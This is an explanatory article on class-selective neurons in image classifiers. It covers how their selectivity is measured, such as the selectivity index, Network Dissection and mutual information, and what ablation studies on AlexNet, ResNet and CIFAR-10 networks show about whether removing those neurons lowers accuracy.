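# Class-selective neurons in image classifiers and whether they matter

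## What is a class-selective neuron, and what would show that it matters?

An image classifier assigns a picture a label from a fixed list. ImageNet, the photograph collection behind much of the research on classifiers, has a thousand labels, including about a hundred dog breeds. Modern classifiers are neural networks, which compute the label through many layers of simple arithmetic units called neurons. Training on labelled examples sets the numbers used in this arithmetic. Researchers have found that some neurons in trained networks, called class-selective neurons, respond strongly to one class, such as Labrador retrievers, and weakly to the rest.

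Researchers have argued since 2018 about whether a network uses its Labrador neurons to recognize Labradors. They disagree partly because "the neuron matters" can mean at least five different things.

### From pixels to class scores

Most of the experiments use convolutional networks. *Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs / ConvNets)*, from the course notes of Stanford CS231n, describes a very small one for CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny pictures in ten classes. Each picture is 32 × 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel. The first layer has 12 filters, each a small block of weights, for instance 5 × 5 pixels by 3 colours, or 75 weights. The network lays a filter over one patch of the picture, multiplies each of the 75 values there by the corresponding weight, and adds up the products plus a constant called the bias. It repeats this at every position. The resulting grid of numbers, called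 a feature map, shows where in the picture the filter's pattern occurs.

Twelve filters produce twelve feature maps. A step called ReLU then replaces every negative number with zero, and a pooling step shrinks each map to 16 × 16. That leaves 16 × 16 × 12 = 3,072 numbers. For each of the ten classes, the final layer computes a separate weighted sum of these numbers, called the class score. The network predicts the class with the highest score.

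Training determines which pattern each filter responds to. It compares the class scores with the correct labels and adjusts all the weights, a little at a time, so that the correct class scores higher. Larger networks stack many convolutional layers, and the filters in the later ones work on the feature maps of the layer before. The CIFAR-10 network in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) has 11 such layers and 2,816 feature maps. Maps at different depths respond to different patterns. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) describes textures and shapes in the lower layers, and dog heads and bicycle wheels in the higher ones.

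In the Stanford notes, each number in a feature map is the output of a separate neuron. Researchers who study selectivity count the whole map as one neuron, often called a "unit", because one filter produces all of it. Counting each map as one neuron, the small CIFAR-10 network has 12 hidden neurons and 10 output neurons.

Training makes the ten output neurons selective, and a Labrador score that did not rise for Labradors would be a training failure. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, leave the final layer out of all their analyses because in a classification task it has to be class-selective by definition. In ordinary training, the labels are compared only with the final scores, and no rule requires any hidden neuron to favour a class. Class selectivity in hidden neurons is therefore a discovery about the network, and one can ask what purpose it serves.

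### The selectivity index

Morcos and colleagues borrowed their measure from neuroscience. They first average a neuron's response over all positions in its feature map, so that each picture yields one number. Next they average over all the test pictures of each class, which yields one mean per class. They take the highest of these class means, $\mu_{max}$, and the mean response to all the other classes, $\mu_{-max}$, and compute

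$$\text{selectivity index} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

Suppose a neuron's mean response is 2.0 to Labradors and 0.4 to all other classes. Its selectivity index is (2.0 − 0.4) / (2.0 + 0.4) = 1.6 / 2.4 = 0.67. A neuron with the same mean response to every class has an index of 0, and a neuron that responds to only one class has an index of 1.

The index depends only on the ratio of the two means, so a high index does not imply a strong response. Means of 2.0 and 0.4 have a ratio of five to one and give an index of 0.67, as do means of 0.02 and 0.004. The formula also assumes that responses never fall below zero, which holds after the ReLU step, as Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) point out in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*. If the means were 2.0 for the preferred class and −0.4 for the other classes, the index would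 be 1.5, which is meaningless on a scale from 0 to 1.

Selectivity in this sense is a matter of degree, and there is no natural cut-off above which a neuron counts as "class-selective". Morcos and colleagues concede that the index is an imperfect measure of information, because a neuron that carries a little information about every class gets a low value. Several rival measures exist.

The index also measures selectivity only for labelled classes. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, describe a neuron in the ImageNet classifier InceptionV1 that responds to dogs' heads from any angle. This neuron is concept-selective, because many of the breed classes share the visual concept "dog head". Evidence about concept-selective neurons does not necessarily apply to class-selective ones, or vice versa.

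### Ablation and accuracy

Experimenters test what a neuron contributes by ablating it, which means fixing its output at one value regardless of the picture. Morcos and colleagues tried both zero and the neuron's average response. Using the average did more damage, and they settled on zero. Zhou and colleagues set the neuron's weights and bias to zero, which also silences it for every picture.

In the small CIFAR-10 network, ablating one neuron turns 256 of the 3,072 numbers that reach the final layer into zeros, so each class score loses 256 terms from its sum. All the other weights stay at their trained values. The experimenter then runs the damaged network on test pictures that were not used in training and counts the errors.

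Overall accuracy is the share of all test pictures that the network classifies correctly, and class accuracy is the same share for the pictures of one class. Zhou and colleagues note that if every class has equally many test pictures, the loss of overall accuracy is the average of the losses of class accuracy. This average can hide a large loss in one class. One of their datasets, Places, has 365 classes of scenes with 200 test pictures each, 73,000 in total. If an ablation makes the network fail on 100 more pictures of one class and changes nothing else, accuracy for that class falls by 50 percentage points, while overall accuracy falls by 0.14 percentage points. Zhou and colleagues therefore also record the maximum class drop, which is the largest loss of accuracy that an ablation causes in any one class.

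### Five claims inside "it matters"

With these terms one can take the phrase apart. Someone who holds that class-selective neurons matter might be claiming any of the following:

1. The trained network loses overall accuracy when an experimenter ablates the neuron.
2. The trained network loses accuracy on some class, whatever happens to the average. This need not be the class that the neuron responds to most.
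3. The network loses accuracy only when a whole group of such neurons goes at once.
4. Training could not have produced an equally accurate network without neurons of this kind.
5. Such neurons helped training along, whether or not the finished network still uses them.

One of these claims can be true while another is false. The Places arithmetic shows that a neuron could be important for one class and barely affect overall accuracy. The group claim matters when several neurons carry the same information. If two neurons both respond to Labradors and either one is enough, removing one changes nothing, but removing both may severely reduce accuracy on Labradors. Redundancy of this kind is likely when removing both neurons causes a larger loss than the sum of the losses from removing each alone. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative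 Ablation* (2018) mentions earlier experiments that found this pattern for many pairs of neurons.

The two claims about training need a different kind of experiment. Ablation removes a neuron from a network whose other weights were trained with that neuron present. Even if accuracy drops sharply, training might have found another solution had the neuron never been available. Leavitt and Morcos make this objection to the whole ablation literature in *Selectivity considered harmful*. They instead train new networks with a penalty on selectivity added to the training objective, and measure how accurate these networks become.

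Even if a network performs perfectly well when trained with a penalty on class selectivity, selectivity could still help networks trained without the penalty. It might help them learn, even if they could have learned another way and no longer need it once trained. To test whether selectivity matters more at some points in training than at others, Ranadive and colleagues ablated neurons at successive stages and also suppressed selectivity from different starting points.

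Claims about removal concern particular neurons in one trained network, so an experimenter can test them on that network in an afternoon. Testing a claim about training requires training more networks, because the claim is about class-selective neurons in general.

### Why the response alone settles none of this

The selectivity index measures how a neuron responds to images. It doesn't measure how later layers use that response, which determines the effect of removing the neuron. For example, a neuron might respond only to Labradors, giving it an index of 1, but have outgoing weights that are all zero. Ablating it would not change any class score. Its outgoing weights might instead raise all ten class scores by the same amount, in which case ablating it would not change the ranking of the classes. More realistically, later layers might use the neuron a little and rely on other neurons for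 the same information.

We should expect some correlation between neuron activity and class in any network that works. A neuron that responds to fur, or to the lawns where dogs are often photographed, will respond differently to Labradors and lorries whether or not the network uses it to tell them apart. Meta AI (2020) asked whether class selectivity is "part of the engine or part of the exhaust", since a car's exhaust varies with its speed but doesn't propel it.

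More recent papers give evidence that how a neuron responds to a class can differ from how the network uses that neuron. *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?* (2026) presents networks in which many separate neurons retain the same information, while later layers combine their contributions with different strengths and sometimes opposite signs. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) reports a clearer example in a vision transformer, a classifier that splits the image into patches instead of using a stack of sliding filters. In the deeper layers, the activations represented the class increasingly well, but the most strongly activated features no longer drove the classification and instead inhibited it.

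Selective neurons may still matter. Correlation can't settle the question, but sometimes an intervention confirms what the responses suggested. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) describes a model with regions of face-selective units, and raises the same concern that these might be "merely correlated readouts" of processing elsewhere. Suppressing the face regions impaired face recognition, and driving them induced it. This is good evidence that groups of units matter in that model, but it doesn't show whether a single neuron in a convolutional classifier would pass a similar test.

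The finished network's responses are even weaker evidence for the claims about training. They cannot show what a different training run would have produced, and a neuron that was useful in the first few passes through the data may respond much the same way after training as one that was never useful.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, turn this into advice about hypotheses. "If selectivity is important, we should find selective neurons" is testable but weak, because such neurons could exist for other reasons. A better hypothesis predicts that ablating them lowers test accuracy. An even better one predicts where and by how much. For example, ablating a neuron selective for curves should lower accuracy on pictures of round objects, in proportion to the neuron's selectivity. They also recommend testing a competing hypothesis in the same experiment,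 that the network relies on patterns spread over many neurons, so disabling such a pattern does more harm than disabling any single neuron.

### How the question came up

For years, much of the work on explaining networks examined only how neurons responded. Researchers would pick a neuron and display the pictures that excited it most, or have an algorithm generate a picture that excited it even more. If the pictures showed cats, they called it a "cat neuron". They were following an example from neuroscience, where decades of recordings from single cells had turned up the famous "Jennifer Aniston neurons", among others. In a more careful version of this practice, Olah and colleagues study the curve detectors of InceptionV1 by also examining the weights that lead into the neurons and how later layers use the neurons' outputs, which provides evidence that pictures alone can't. They acknowledge,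 though, that researchers disagree about whether networks consist of meaningful features at all.

In 2018 Morcos and colleagues tested the assumption and found that class selectivity was a poor predictor of how much removing a neuron harms the network. Morcos and Barrett (2018) described the result for a general audience in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*: cat neurons were no more important than "confusing" neurons with no obvious preference. If that was right, the displays had drawn attention to neurons that were easy to describe but had no special role in the computation. Within months, Zhou and colleagues replied that the conclusion changes when accuracy is measured class by class. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026), which tests whether large weights mark the important parts of a network, compares the Morcos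 and Zhou studies and notes that they used different measures, one tied to overall generalization and the other to the accuracy of particular classes.

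## How selective are these neurons, and does the answer depend on the measure?

Researchers must identify a network's class-selective neurons before they can remove them. They have done this in at least six ways, and a neuron that looks like a near-perfect detector on one measure can look barely selective on another.

Much of the evidence comes from AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier with five convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. A neuron in a fully connected layer produces one number for the whole image instead of a map. The last convolutional layer, conv5, has 256 neurons. The fully connected layers fc6 and fc7 have 4,096 each, and the output layer, fc8, has one per class.

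### The strongest responses

One way to measure selectivity is to look at the pictures that excite a neuron most. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, did this for two networks with AlexNet's architecture, one that classified ImageNet's objects and one that classified 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries. For each neuron, they took the 60 pictures it responded to most strongly, cut out the regions that drove the response, and asked online workers to name the common theme and mark the pictures that did not fit it. A neuron's precision is the share of the 60 that fit. About 60% of the neurons in each layer had a precision above 75%, with themes ranging from colours and lines to whole scenes.

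In the ImageNet network, 15 of the 256 neurons in the pooled output of conv5 detected dogs, and several more detected parts of dogs, such as legs. The scene network had six neurons that each detected a particular type of lamp, although its training images had no lamp labels.

A neuron can look selective in the 60 pictures that activate it most, yet may not respond to every picture of its preferred class. In *Selectivity metrics provide misleading estimates of the selectivity of single units*, Gale, Blything and colleagues (2019) ran AlexNet on about 1.2 million ImageNet photographs and kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly. They analysed the responses of 233 neurons in conv5, 2,738 in fc6 and 2,239 in fc7. The most precise neuron in fc6 looked like a monarch butterfly detector, since 59 of its top 60 pictures showed one. But the photographs included about 1,240 monarchs, so the top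 60 covered fewer than 5% of them. The neuron's responses to the rest ranged down to zero, which was the most common value and occurred for 72 monarchs. Since all the photographs kept were correctly classified, the network must have recognized those 72 without any signal from this neuron.

So a very strong response from this neuron is good evidence that the image shows a monarch, and precision measures only how good that evidence is. A weak response is poor evidence that the image doesn't show one.

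Gale and colleagues counted how many of a neuron's top 100 pictures shared one ImageNet label, and found an average precision of 9.6% in conv5, 12.1% in fc6 and 15.4% in fc7. These figures aren't comparable with the 75% threshold, because the online workers could choose any theme. If a neuron's top 100 pictures showed two dogs from each of 50 breeds, the workers would have called it a perfect dog detector, but its precision by ImageNet label would have been only 2%.

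Another technique, activation maximization, synthesizes images that excite a neuron. Adjusting the pixels directly tends to produce noise, so Gale and colleagues used a second network to generate realistic images and searched for ones that excited each AlexNet neuron. They showed grids of 100 such images to 333 volunteers and asked whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80% of viewers said yes for 59.3% of output neurons, but for only 4.3% of conv5 neurons and 3.1% of fc6 neurons.

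The output neurons are a useful check on the method, because training forces them to be class-selective. When viewers agreed on a name for an output neuron's images, the name matched the trained class 95.4% of the time. In conv5, the agreed name never matched the class with the highest selectivity index. For example, everyone who saw the images for one conv5 neuron thought they contained dogs, and the photograph that activated the neuron most was of a flat-coated retriever, but the neuron's highest average response was to a class that wasn't a dog.

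### Overlap with labelled regions

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the human judges with a fixed procedure. They assembled a dataset called Broden, with labels for 1,197 concepts: objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Most of the labels mark exactly which pixels show the concept. The procedure scores a neuron as follows:

1. Record the neuron's feature map for every picture, and find the threshold that its response exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions.
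2. Enlarge each map to the size of the picture and mark the regions above the threshold. Call these regions $M$.
3. For each concept, take the labelled regions $L$ and compute the "intersection over union", summed over the pictures:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\sum |M \cap L|}{\sum |M \cup L|}$$

4. If the highest score exceeds 0.04, count the neuron as a detector of that concept.

The score for "dog" falls if the neuron is active outside dogs or inactive on them. This improves on precision, but the threshold is low. If the neuron's active regions and the dogs cover equal areas, the neuron passes when about 8% of each area overlaps. The best bus and aeroplane detectors in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) scored above 0.25, which means an overlap of more than 40% if the areas are again equal.

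Scores are low partly because the first step counts a neuron as active at only 0.5% of positions. If dogs filled 5% of the total area, a neuron that was active only on dogs could score at most 0.1. Bau and colleagues report that changing the score required to count as a detector changes the number of detectors but leaves the ranking of networks stable. The method is therefore better for comparing networks than for establishing that a particular neuron detects dogs.

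Human raters have also checked the labels. In an AlexNet trained on scenes, they agreed on a meaning for 194 of the 256 neurons in conv5. Of these, 114 responded to objects, 21 to scenes, 16 to parts, and 43 to textures, colours or materials. Raters accepted the automatic label for 71% of the 194, compared with 91% for descriptions written by people. A neuron that responds to a concept missing from Broden's vocabulary will score badly. The procedure also keeps only the best label for each neuron, though some neurons match more than one concept. For example, one neuron in the GoogLeNet network responded to both horses and dogs.

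### What the selectivity index hides

The selectivity index compares a neuron's response to the class that activates it most with its average response to all the other classes. With a thousand classes, that average can be low even if the neuron responds strongly to several of them.

Suppose a neuron responds at 1 to every picture of 120 dog breeds and at 0 to everything else. Its highest class mean is 1. Of the other 999 classes, 119 also have a mean of 1, so the average over those classes is 119/999, or about 0.119. The index is

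$$\frac{1 - 0.119}{1 + 0.119} \approx 0.79$$

Neurons with similar class selectivity indices can respond to very different numbers of classes. A neuron that responds equally to $k$ of $N$ classes, and not at all to the rest, has an index of $(N-k)/(N+k-2)$, so a neuron that responds only to Labradors scores 1. In ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, a neuron that responds equally to 120 dog breeds and nothing else still scores 0.79, even though its response doesn't distinguish a Labrador from a poodle. In CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, a neuron that responds equally to just two of them scores 0.80.

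Mutual information treats these neurons very differently. It measures how much a neuron's response reduces uncertainty about the class, in bits. Identifying one of 1,000 equally common classes takes about 10 bits. For idealized neurons that are simply on or off, the two measures give these values:

| Classes that switch the neuron on, out of 1,000 | Selectivity index | Mutual information (bits) |
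|---|---|---|
| 1 (Labradors) | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.08 |
| 120 (all dog breeds) | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| 500 | 0.33 | 1.00 |

The two measures rank the neurons in opposite order. The Labrador neuron is off for 999 of the 1,000 classes, so on most pictures it provides almost no information about which class is present. Morcos and colleagues saw a similar divergence in real networks. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, batch normalization, a technique that standardizes neurons' responses during training, lowered the selectivity index and raised mutual information.

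Real neurons also score nearly as high for their second-best class as for their best. Gale and colleagues found that in fc7 the index averaged 0.848 for the best class and 0.831 for the second-best. One neuron there scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws. Calling it a "maypole neuron" would be a mistake despite its high index, because the most common class among the pictures that activated it most strongly was orangutans, at 14%.

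Averaging within a class causes a separate problem. Gale and colleagues constructed artificial data with ten classes of 100 pictures. A neuron that responded to only one picture had an index of 1, the same as a neuron that responded to all 100 pictures of one class and nothing else. The index can also be far too low. A neuron that responded strongly to every picture, but always slightly more to those of one class, had an index of 0.06, even though a threshold could have separated that class perfectly.

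Leavitt and Morcos chose the selectivity index because it resembles many widely used measures, is easy to compute and is differentiable. Their experiments needed a differentiable index so that a training algorithm could calculate how to change each weight to raise or lower it. They also confirmed that their method changed selectivity on a second, non-differentiable measure.

### Counting misses and false alarms

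The strictest test requires every picture of a class to excite a neuron more than every picture outside the class. Gale and colleagues found no hidden neurons in AlexNet that passed, although earlier researchers had found many that did in small recurrent networks trained to recall sequences of letters or words.

A graded version of the test measures the share of a class's images that activate the neuron more than any image from outside the class. This share averaged below 0.25% in each of conv5, fc6 and fc7, while the selectivity index averaged 0.49, 0.84 and 0.85 in those layers.

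The output neurons also do badly on the graded test, averaging only about 5% even though they are the class scores themselves, so a low result doesn't show that a neuron's selectivity is an illusion. The goldfinch neuron, one of the best, scored only 8.4%, although almost all goldfinch pictures activated it more strongly than most other pictures did. A single unusual picture from another class can sharply lower a neuron's score, and Gale and colleagues acknowledge that the test is too narrow. Still, the hidden neurons scored at least twenty times lower than the output neurons, so the test's strictness alone doesn't explain their low scores.

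In a second paper, *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020), Gale, Martin and colleagues used measures from signal detection, counting any response above a chosen threshold as a detection. The hit rate is the share of the class's pictures above the threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the share of all other pictures above it. Informedness is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. They looked for the class and threshold that gave the highest informedness.

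Even a neuron with high informedness for a class can respond mostly to pictures of other classes. For Labradors, the imaginary dog neuron has a hit rate of 100% and a false-alarm rate of 11.9%, so its informedness is 0.88. But if there are 50 pictures per class, 6,000 pictures exceed the threshold and only 50 of them show Labradors. The same false-alarm rate produces more false alarms per hit when the class is rarer.

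Gale and colleagues therefore examined hit rates and false-alarm rates separately. The most selective neurons in AlexNet had a poor hit rate, a high false-alarm rate, or both. The same was true of neurons in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet that Network Dissection had labelled as object detectors. They concluded that convolutional image classifiers do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers.

This is convincing if a "detector" has to identify a class alone. Hidden neurons don't have to, because the next layer adds up the outputs of many. Each of the six lamp neurons in the scene network would have a poor hit rate for lamps in general if it responded only to its own type, but the six together might cover most lamps. A poor hit rate is evidence that a neuron doesn't represent a whole class, but much weaker evidence that it doesn't help recognize that class.

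In *Selective Is Selective, or Not?*, Lado and Dobs (2025) found similar disagreement among four measures of face selectivity in a VGG-16 network trained to recognize both faces and objects. When they treated each position in a feature map separately, up to 20% of positions counted as face-selective under a ratio index, which requires responses to faces to be at least twice as strong as responses to other things. At most 3% did under the other three measures, which take the variability of responses into account. For whole feature maps, one of those three was the most permissive, with up to 35% of maps counting as face-selective.

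These disagreements made little difference to how much information the selected maps carried. Lado and Dobs used each measure to choose 96 feature maps and trained simple classifiers to identify 100 people from those maps' responses. Accuracy was very similar for all four measures.

### Selectivity and depth

Morcos and colleagues found that the selectivity index rises with depth in their CIFAR-10 network and their 50-layer ImageNet network. In AlexNet, precision and the graded version of the strict test also rise in the higher layers. Network Dissection reports a compatible pattern for concepts. Colours and textures dominate the first two convolutional layers, and more objects and parts appear in the fifth.

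The trend is less certain outside these cases. In the face study by Lado and Dobs, only the ratio index rose clearly with depth. Where the trend holds, selective neurons drawn from a whole network will include more from late layers than unselective neurons will, so any difference between the two groups could come from depth instead of selectivity.

### Which "dog detectors" survive?

Some hidden neurons respond most strongly to pictures that people readily recognize as dogs, and training on pictures of dogs can produce such neurons. When Zhou and colleagues further trained a scene-trained AlexNet on ImageNet, several neurons that had responded to other things became dog detectors.

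These experiments provide no support for the stronger claim that a hidden neuron responds to most dogs and to little else. The evidence against that claim is less direct than it looks, because Gale and colleagues scored AlexNet's neurons against individual ImageNet classes, such as Labradors, and not against dogs in general. Their AlexNet results are strong evidence against Labrador detectors, but they don't establish how many dogs of all breeds a general dog neuron would miss, or how often it would respond to cats.

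A high selectivity index supports neither claim by itself, because in AlexNet another class usually has nearly the same score. If removing the maypole neuron harmed the network, we would have little reason to expect it to affect maypole classification in particular.

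## Does removing class-selective neurons lower a network's overall accuracy?

The selectivity index is a flawed guide to what a neuron detects, but it gives every neuron a score, so experimenters can test whether removing higher-scoring neurons lowers accuracy more. In most of the layers they have tested, it does not. The main exception is the last layers of one kind of network, and selective neurons are most common in late layers.

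### One neuron at a time

Morcos and colleagues ablated neurons one at a time in three networks. The simplest was a fully connected network that classified handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The paper describes it as having two hidden layers, although the appendix lists four layer sizes. The other two were the 11-layer CIFAR-10 network and a 50-layer ResNet for ImageNet. A ResNet is a convolutional network with shortcuts that carry the output of one group of layers past the next.

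They measured the damage by test loss instead of accuracy. The usual loss for a classifier is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to the correct label. If removing a neuron lowers that probability from 0.9 to 0.8, the loss on that picture rises from 0.11 to 0.22, even though the network still gives the right answer. Loss can therefore reveal small effects that accuracy misses, but it can also change without changing any of the network's answers.

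Morcos and colleagues compared neurons' selectivity with the damage done by removing them, using Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings of the same neurons. It is 1 if the rankings agree perfectly, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.095 on MNIST and −0.428 on CIFAR-10. Squaring it gives the share of variation in one ranking that the other accounts for, which is under 1% on MNIST and about 18% on CIFAR-10. So selectivity was almost unrelated to damage in the MNIST network, while in the CIFAR-10 network, removing more selective neurons tended to do less damage. They give no coefficient for ImageNet, but report that removing highly selective neurons did no more damage than removing unselective ones.

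A correlation near zero between neurons' selectivity and the effect of removing them means that selective neurons matter about as much as the others, which in a large network isn't much. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018) point out in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* that most neurons, selective or not, can be removed individually with little effect on accuracy.

Removing a single neuron can greatly lower accuracy when a network has few of them. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained an MNIST network with only 20 neurons in its first hidden layer and 10 in its second. It classified 94.6% of the test digits correctly. Removing one first-layer neuron lowered overall accuracy by 44.5 percentage points, and the network could no longer classify most 1s, 4s, 7s and 9s correctly. Removing another lowered accuracy by 11.6 points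 and affected the digit 1 far more than any other. This second neuron was easier to interpret but no more important than the rest, since removing three other neurons individually lowered accuracy by 25.4, 14.6 and 1.4 points. The result agrees with Morcos and colleagues, but the test was slightly different because Meyes and colleagues judged what a neuron was specific to by which digits its removal affected, rather than by its responses.

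### Early layers and late layers

The figure of −0.428 could be misleading because it pools neurons from all layers of the CIFAR-10 network. Selectivity rises with depth in that network, and Morcos and colleagues found that removing neurons from early layers did more damage than removing them from late ones. For example, if every neuron in the first layer had an index of 0.2, every neuron in the last had an index of 0.8, and removing a first-layer neuron did five times the damage, selectivity would correlate negatively with damage across the network even though it made no difference within either layer.

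They therefore computed the correlation separately for each layer. Early layers accounted for the vast majority of the negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship between selectivity and damage. Depth can't be the whole explanation, because removing the more selective neurons within the early layers did less damage.

One proposed reason is that other neurons can stand in for them. In *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2018) used an algorithm to generate a picture for each neuron that excited it much more than the average neuron in its layer. They then measured the share of neurons in that layer that responded to the picture more strongly than the original neuron did. A share near zero suggests that no other neuron detects the same pattern.

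In a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the more selective neurons in the early layers had higher shares, which suggests that they were easier to replace. The link weakened with depth. In the fully connected layer just before the output, neurons were highly selective and their shares were mostly zero. These results would fit the pattern of damage well, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the link was absent in VGG-16, a 16-layer network, trained on ImageNet. They also compared raw response strengths, so a neuron that responds strongly to nearly everything would count as a substitute even if it carried quite different information. And they didn't remove any neurons to check. Substitution is a reasonable guess about early layers, but there is little evidence for it.

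### Is the index to blame?

Morcos and colleagues also repeated the experiments with mutual information, which favours neurons that are informative about many classes. It was also generally a poor predictor of the damage from removing a neuron, although the results were slightly less consistent, with some relationship in the very early and very late layers of the CIFAR-10 network. Since the two measures can rank the same neurons in opposite orders, a quirk of the selectivity index is unlikely to have produced the result.

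Engineers who shrink networks by "pruning" them, or removing the parts that contribute least, have found that removing a filter tends to hurt accuracy more when the absolute values of its weights have a larger sum. Morcos and colleagues found no correlation between this sum and selectivity in the ImageNet network, and a negative one in the CIFAR-10 network. If selectivity were also a good guide to the damage, the correlation should be positive.

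### Could selective neurons be harmful?

The paper also suggests, based on two further sets of experiments, that highly selective neurons may harm a network. Neither set removed selective neurons in particular.

The first set of experiments concerned memorization. Morcos and colleagues shuffled some or all of the labels before training, so that a picture of a frog might be labeled "lorry". No pattern connects the pictures to shuffled labels, so a network can fit them only by memorizing each case. The researchers then removed more and more neurons in random order and tracked accuracy on the training pictures. Networks that had memorized shuffled labels lost accuracy sooner than networks trained on true ones. The same happened when they added random noise to all the neurons at once, which disturbs combinations of neurons as well as single ones. They call a weighted combination of neurons a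 "direction", and a single neuron is the simplest case.

Their explanation is that memorizing takes up more of a network's capacity, so a randomly chosen neuron is more likely to be storing something. The pattern also appeared without shuffling. Among 200 networks of the same design trained on the true CIFAR-10 labels, the five that did best on new pictures withstood removals better than the five that did worst. In a separate set of 192 networks with varied training settings, robustness to removal correlated with test accuracy at 0.914.

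The second set of experiments tested batch normalization, which lowered selectivity in the CIFAR-10 networks. Networks trained with it also withstood random removals much better than those trained without it.

Batch normalization makes networks less dependent on single neurons and also makes their neurons less selective, and networks that depend less on single neurons tend to do better on new pictures. This is weak evidence that selectivity is harmful, because a network can have selective neurons without depending on any one of them. If ten interchangeable neurons all responded to Labradors, for example, the network could lose any one of them without harm. Batch normalization also changes training in several ways, and lower selectivity may be a side effect that does nothing for accuracy. The removal experiments don't show that selectivity is harmful either. A negative correlation between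 a neuron's selectivity and the accuracy lost by removing it shows only that removing selective neurons hurts less, which could be true even if no removal ever improved the network.

Morcos and colleagues found that a neuron's class selectivity is a poor predictor of how much removing it lowers accuracy. They also raised the possibility that selectivity harms the network and called for further work. Leavitt and Morcos later tested that possibility by changing selectivity during training.

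### Removals that help

Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues (2020) did find removals that improved a network. In *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks*, they used versions of AlexNet and VGG-19, a 19-layer relative of VGG-16, that were already trained on ImageNet. They removed neurons one at a time from the fully connected layers fc6 and fc7, which are the same size in both networks. They also used a second measure of selectivity, sparseness, which is high for a neuron that responds to few of the pictures, whatever their class.

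| Layer | Median change in loss after one removal | Correlation of damage with selectivity index | Correlation of damage with sparseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet fc6 | +0.053% | −0.43 | −0.51 |
| AlexNet fc7 | +0.064% | −0.09 | −0.08 |
| VGG-19 fc6 | +0.023% | −0.32 | −0.41 |
| VGG-19 fc7 | +0.030% | −0.10 | −0.13 |

Removing a neuron typically did very little damage, and in fc6, removing the more selective neurons did clearly less. Some removals lowered the loss. Removing one AlexNet neuron with a selectivity index of 0.96 reduced the loss by 0.051%, while removing another with an index of 0.71 raised it by 0.293%.

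The paper's title claims more than this. In AlexNet's fc6, removal lowered the loss for 597 of the 2,048 neurons with a selectivity index above the median, or about 29%. For the rest of that half, removal raised the loss or left it unchanged.

The claim that removal "improves classification performance" also needs care, because the improvement was in the loss. Kanda and colleagues tested each network on 5,000 pictures, the five it handled best from each of the thousand classes. The intact AlexNet already classified 99.4% of these correctly, compared with 56.5% of the full set of 50,000, so removing neurons could have corrected at most about 30 answers. The gains were mostly in confidence on easy pictures and may not carry over to hard ones. Choosing pictures this way also affects the index, because each class mean rests on only five pictures, and the highest of a thousand such means will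 often be high partly by chance.

The word "non-selective" is relative here too, and Kanda and colleagues suggest calling these neurons "relatively non-selective". In AlexNet's fc6, the comparison is between very selective neurons and fairly selective ones, because the median index was 0.90 and a neuron could score 0.89 and still fall in the less selective half.

Kanda and colleagues deleted many neurons at once and varied the proportion of selective ones among those that remained. Networks with a mixture of selective and non-selective neurons did better than networks with only one kind, which suggests that selective neurons are not simply a burden. The measure was top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the network's five highest scores. Removing a selective neuron also tended to hurt accuracy on its own class while slightly improving it on the others,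 which raises the question of whether overall accuracy is the right thing to measure.

These results at least partly disagree with those of Morcos and colleagues about later layers. Kanda and colleagues attribute the conflict to differences in network design or training. Batch normalization is one possible cause, since Morcos and colleagues used it in their convolutional networks and the original designs of AlexNet and VGG-19 predate it. But the conflict is mostly about fc6. In fc7, the last hidden layer, the correlations with the index are −0.09 and −0.10. With 4,096 neurons, these correlations are statistically significant, but they account for only about 1% of the variation in rank, so the fc7 result is in practice consistent with the finding of no relationship.

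### The last module of a ResNet

Ranadive and colleagues found a relationship in the opposite direction. In an appendix, they describe removing neurons from ten fully trained ResNet-50s that differed only in their random starting weights. A ResNet-50 has an initial convolutional layer followed by four groups of layers, numbered as modules 4 to 7. They removed neurons from one module at a time, starting with the most selective, and tracked accuracy on ImageNet as they removed more. For comparison, they also removed neurons from the same module in random order.

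Removing the most selective neurons first lowered accuracy less than random removal did in modules 4, 5 and 6, but more in module 7. The comparison with random removal is needed because removing enough neurons will ruin any network. Both orders remove neurons from the same module, so the tendency of late layers to be more selective can't explain the difference.

Ranadive and colleagues, who include Ari Morcos, describe both findings as consistent with those of Morcos and colleagues, but only the finding for modules 4 to 6 is. Morcos and colleagues report no relationship between selectivity and importance in later layers. If that held in module 7, removing the most selective neurons first should have done about as much damage as removing neurons at random.

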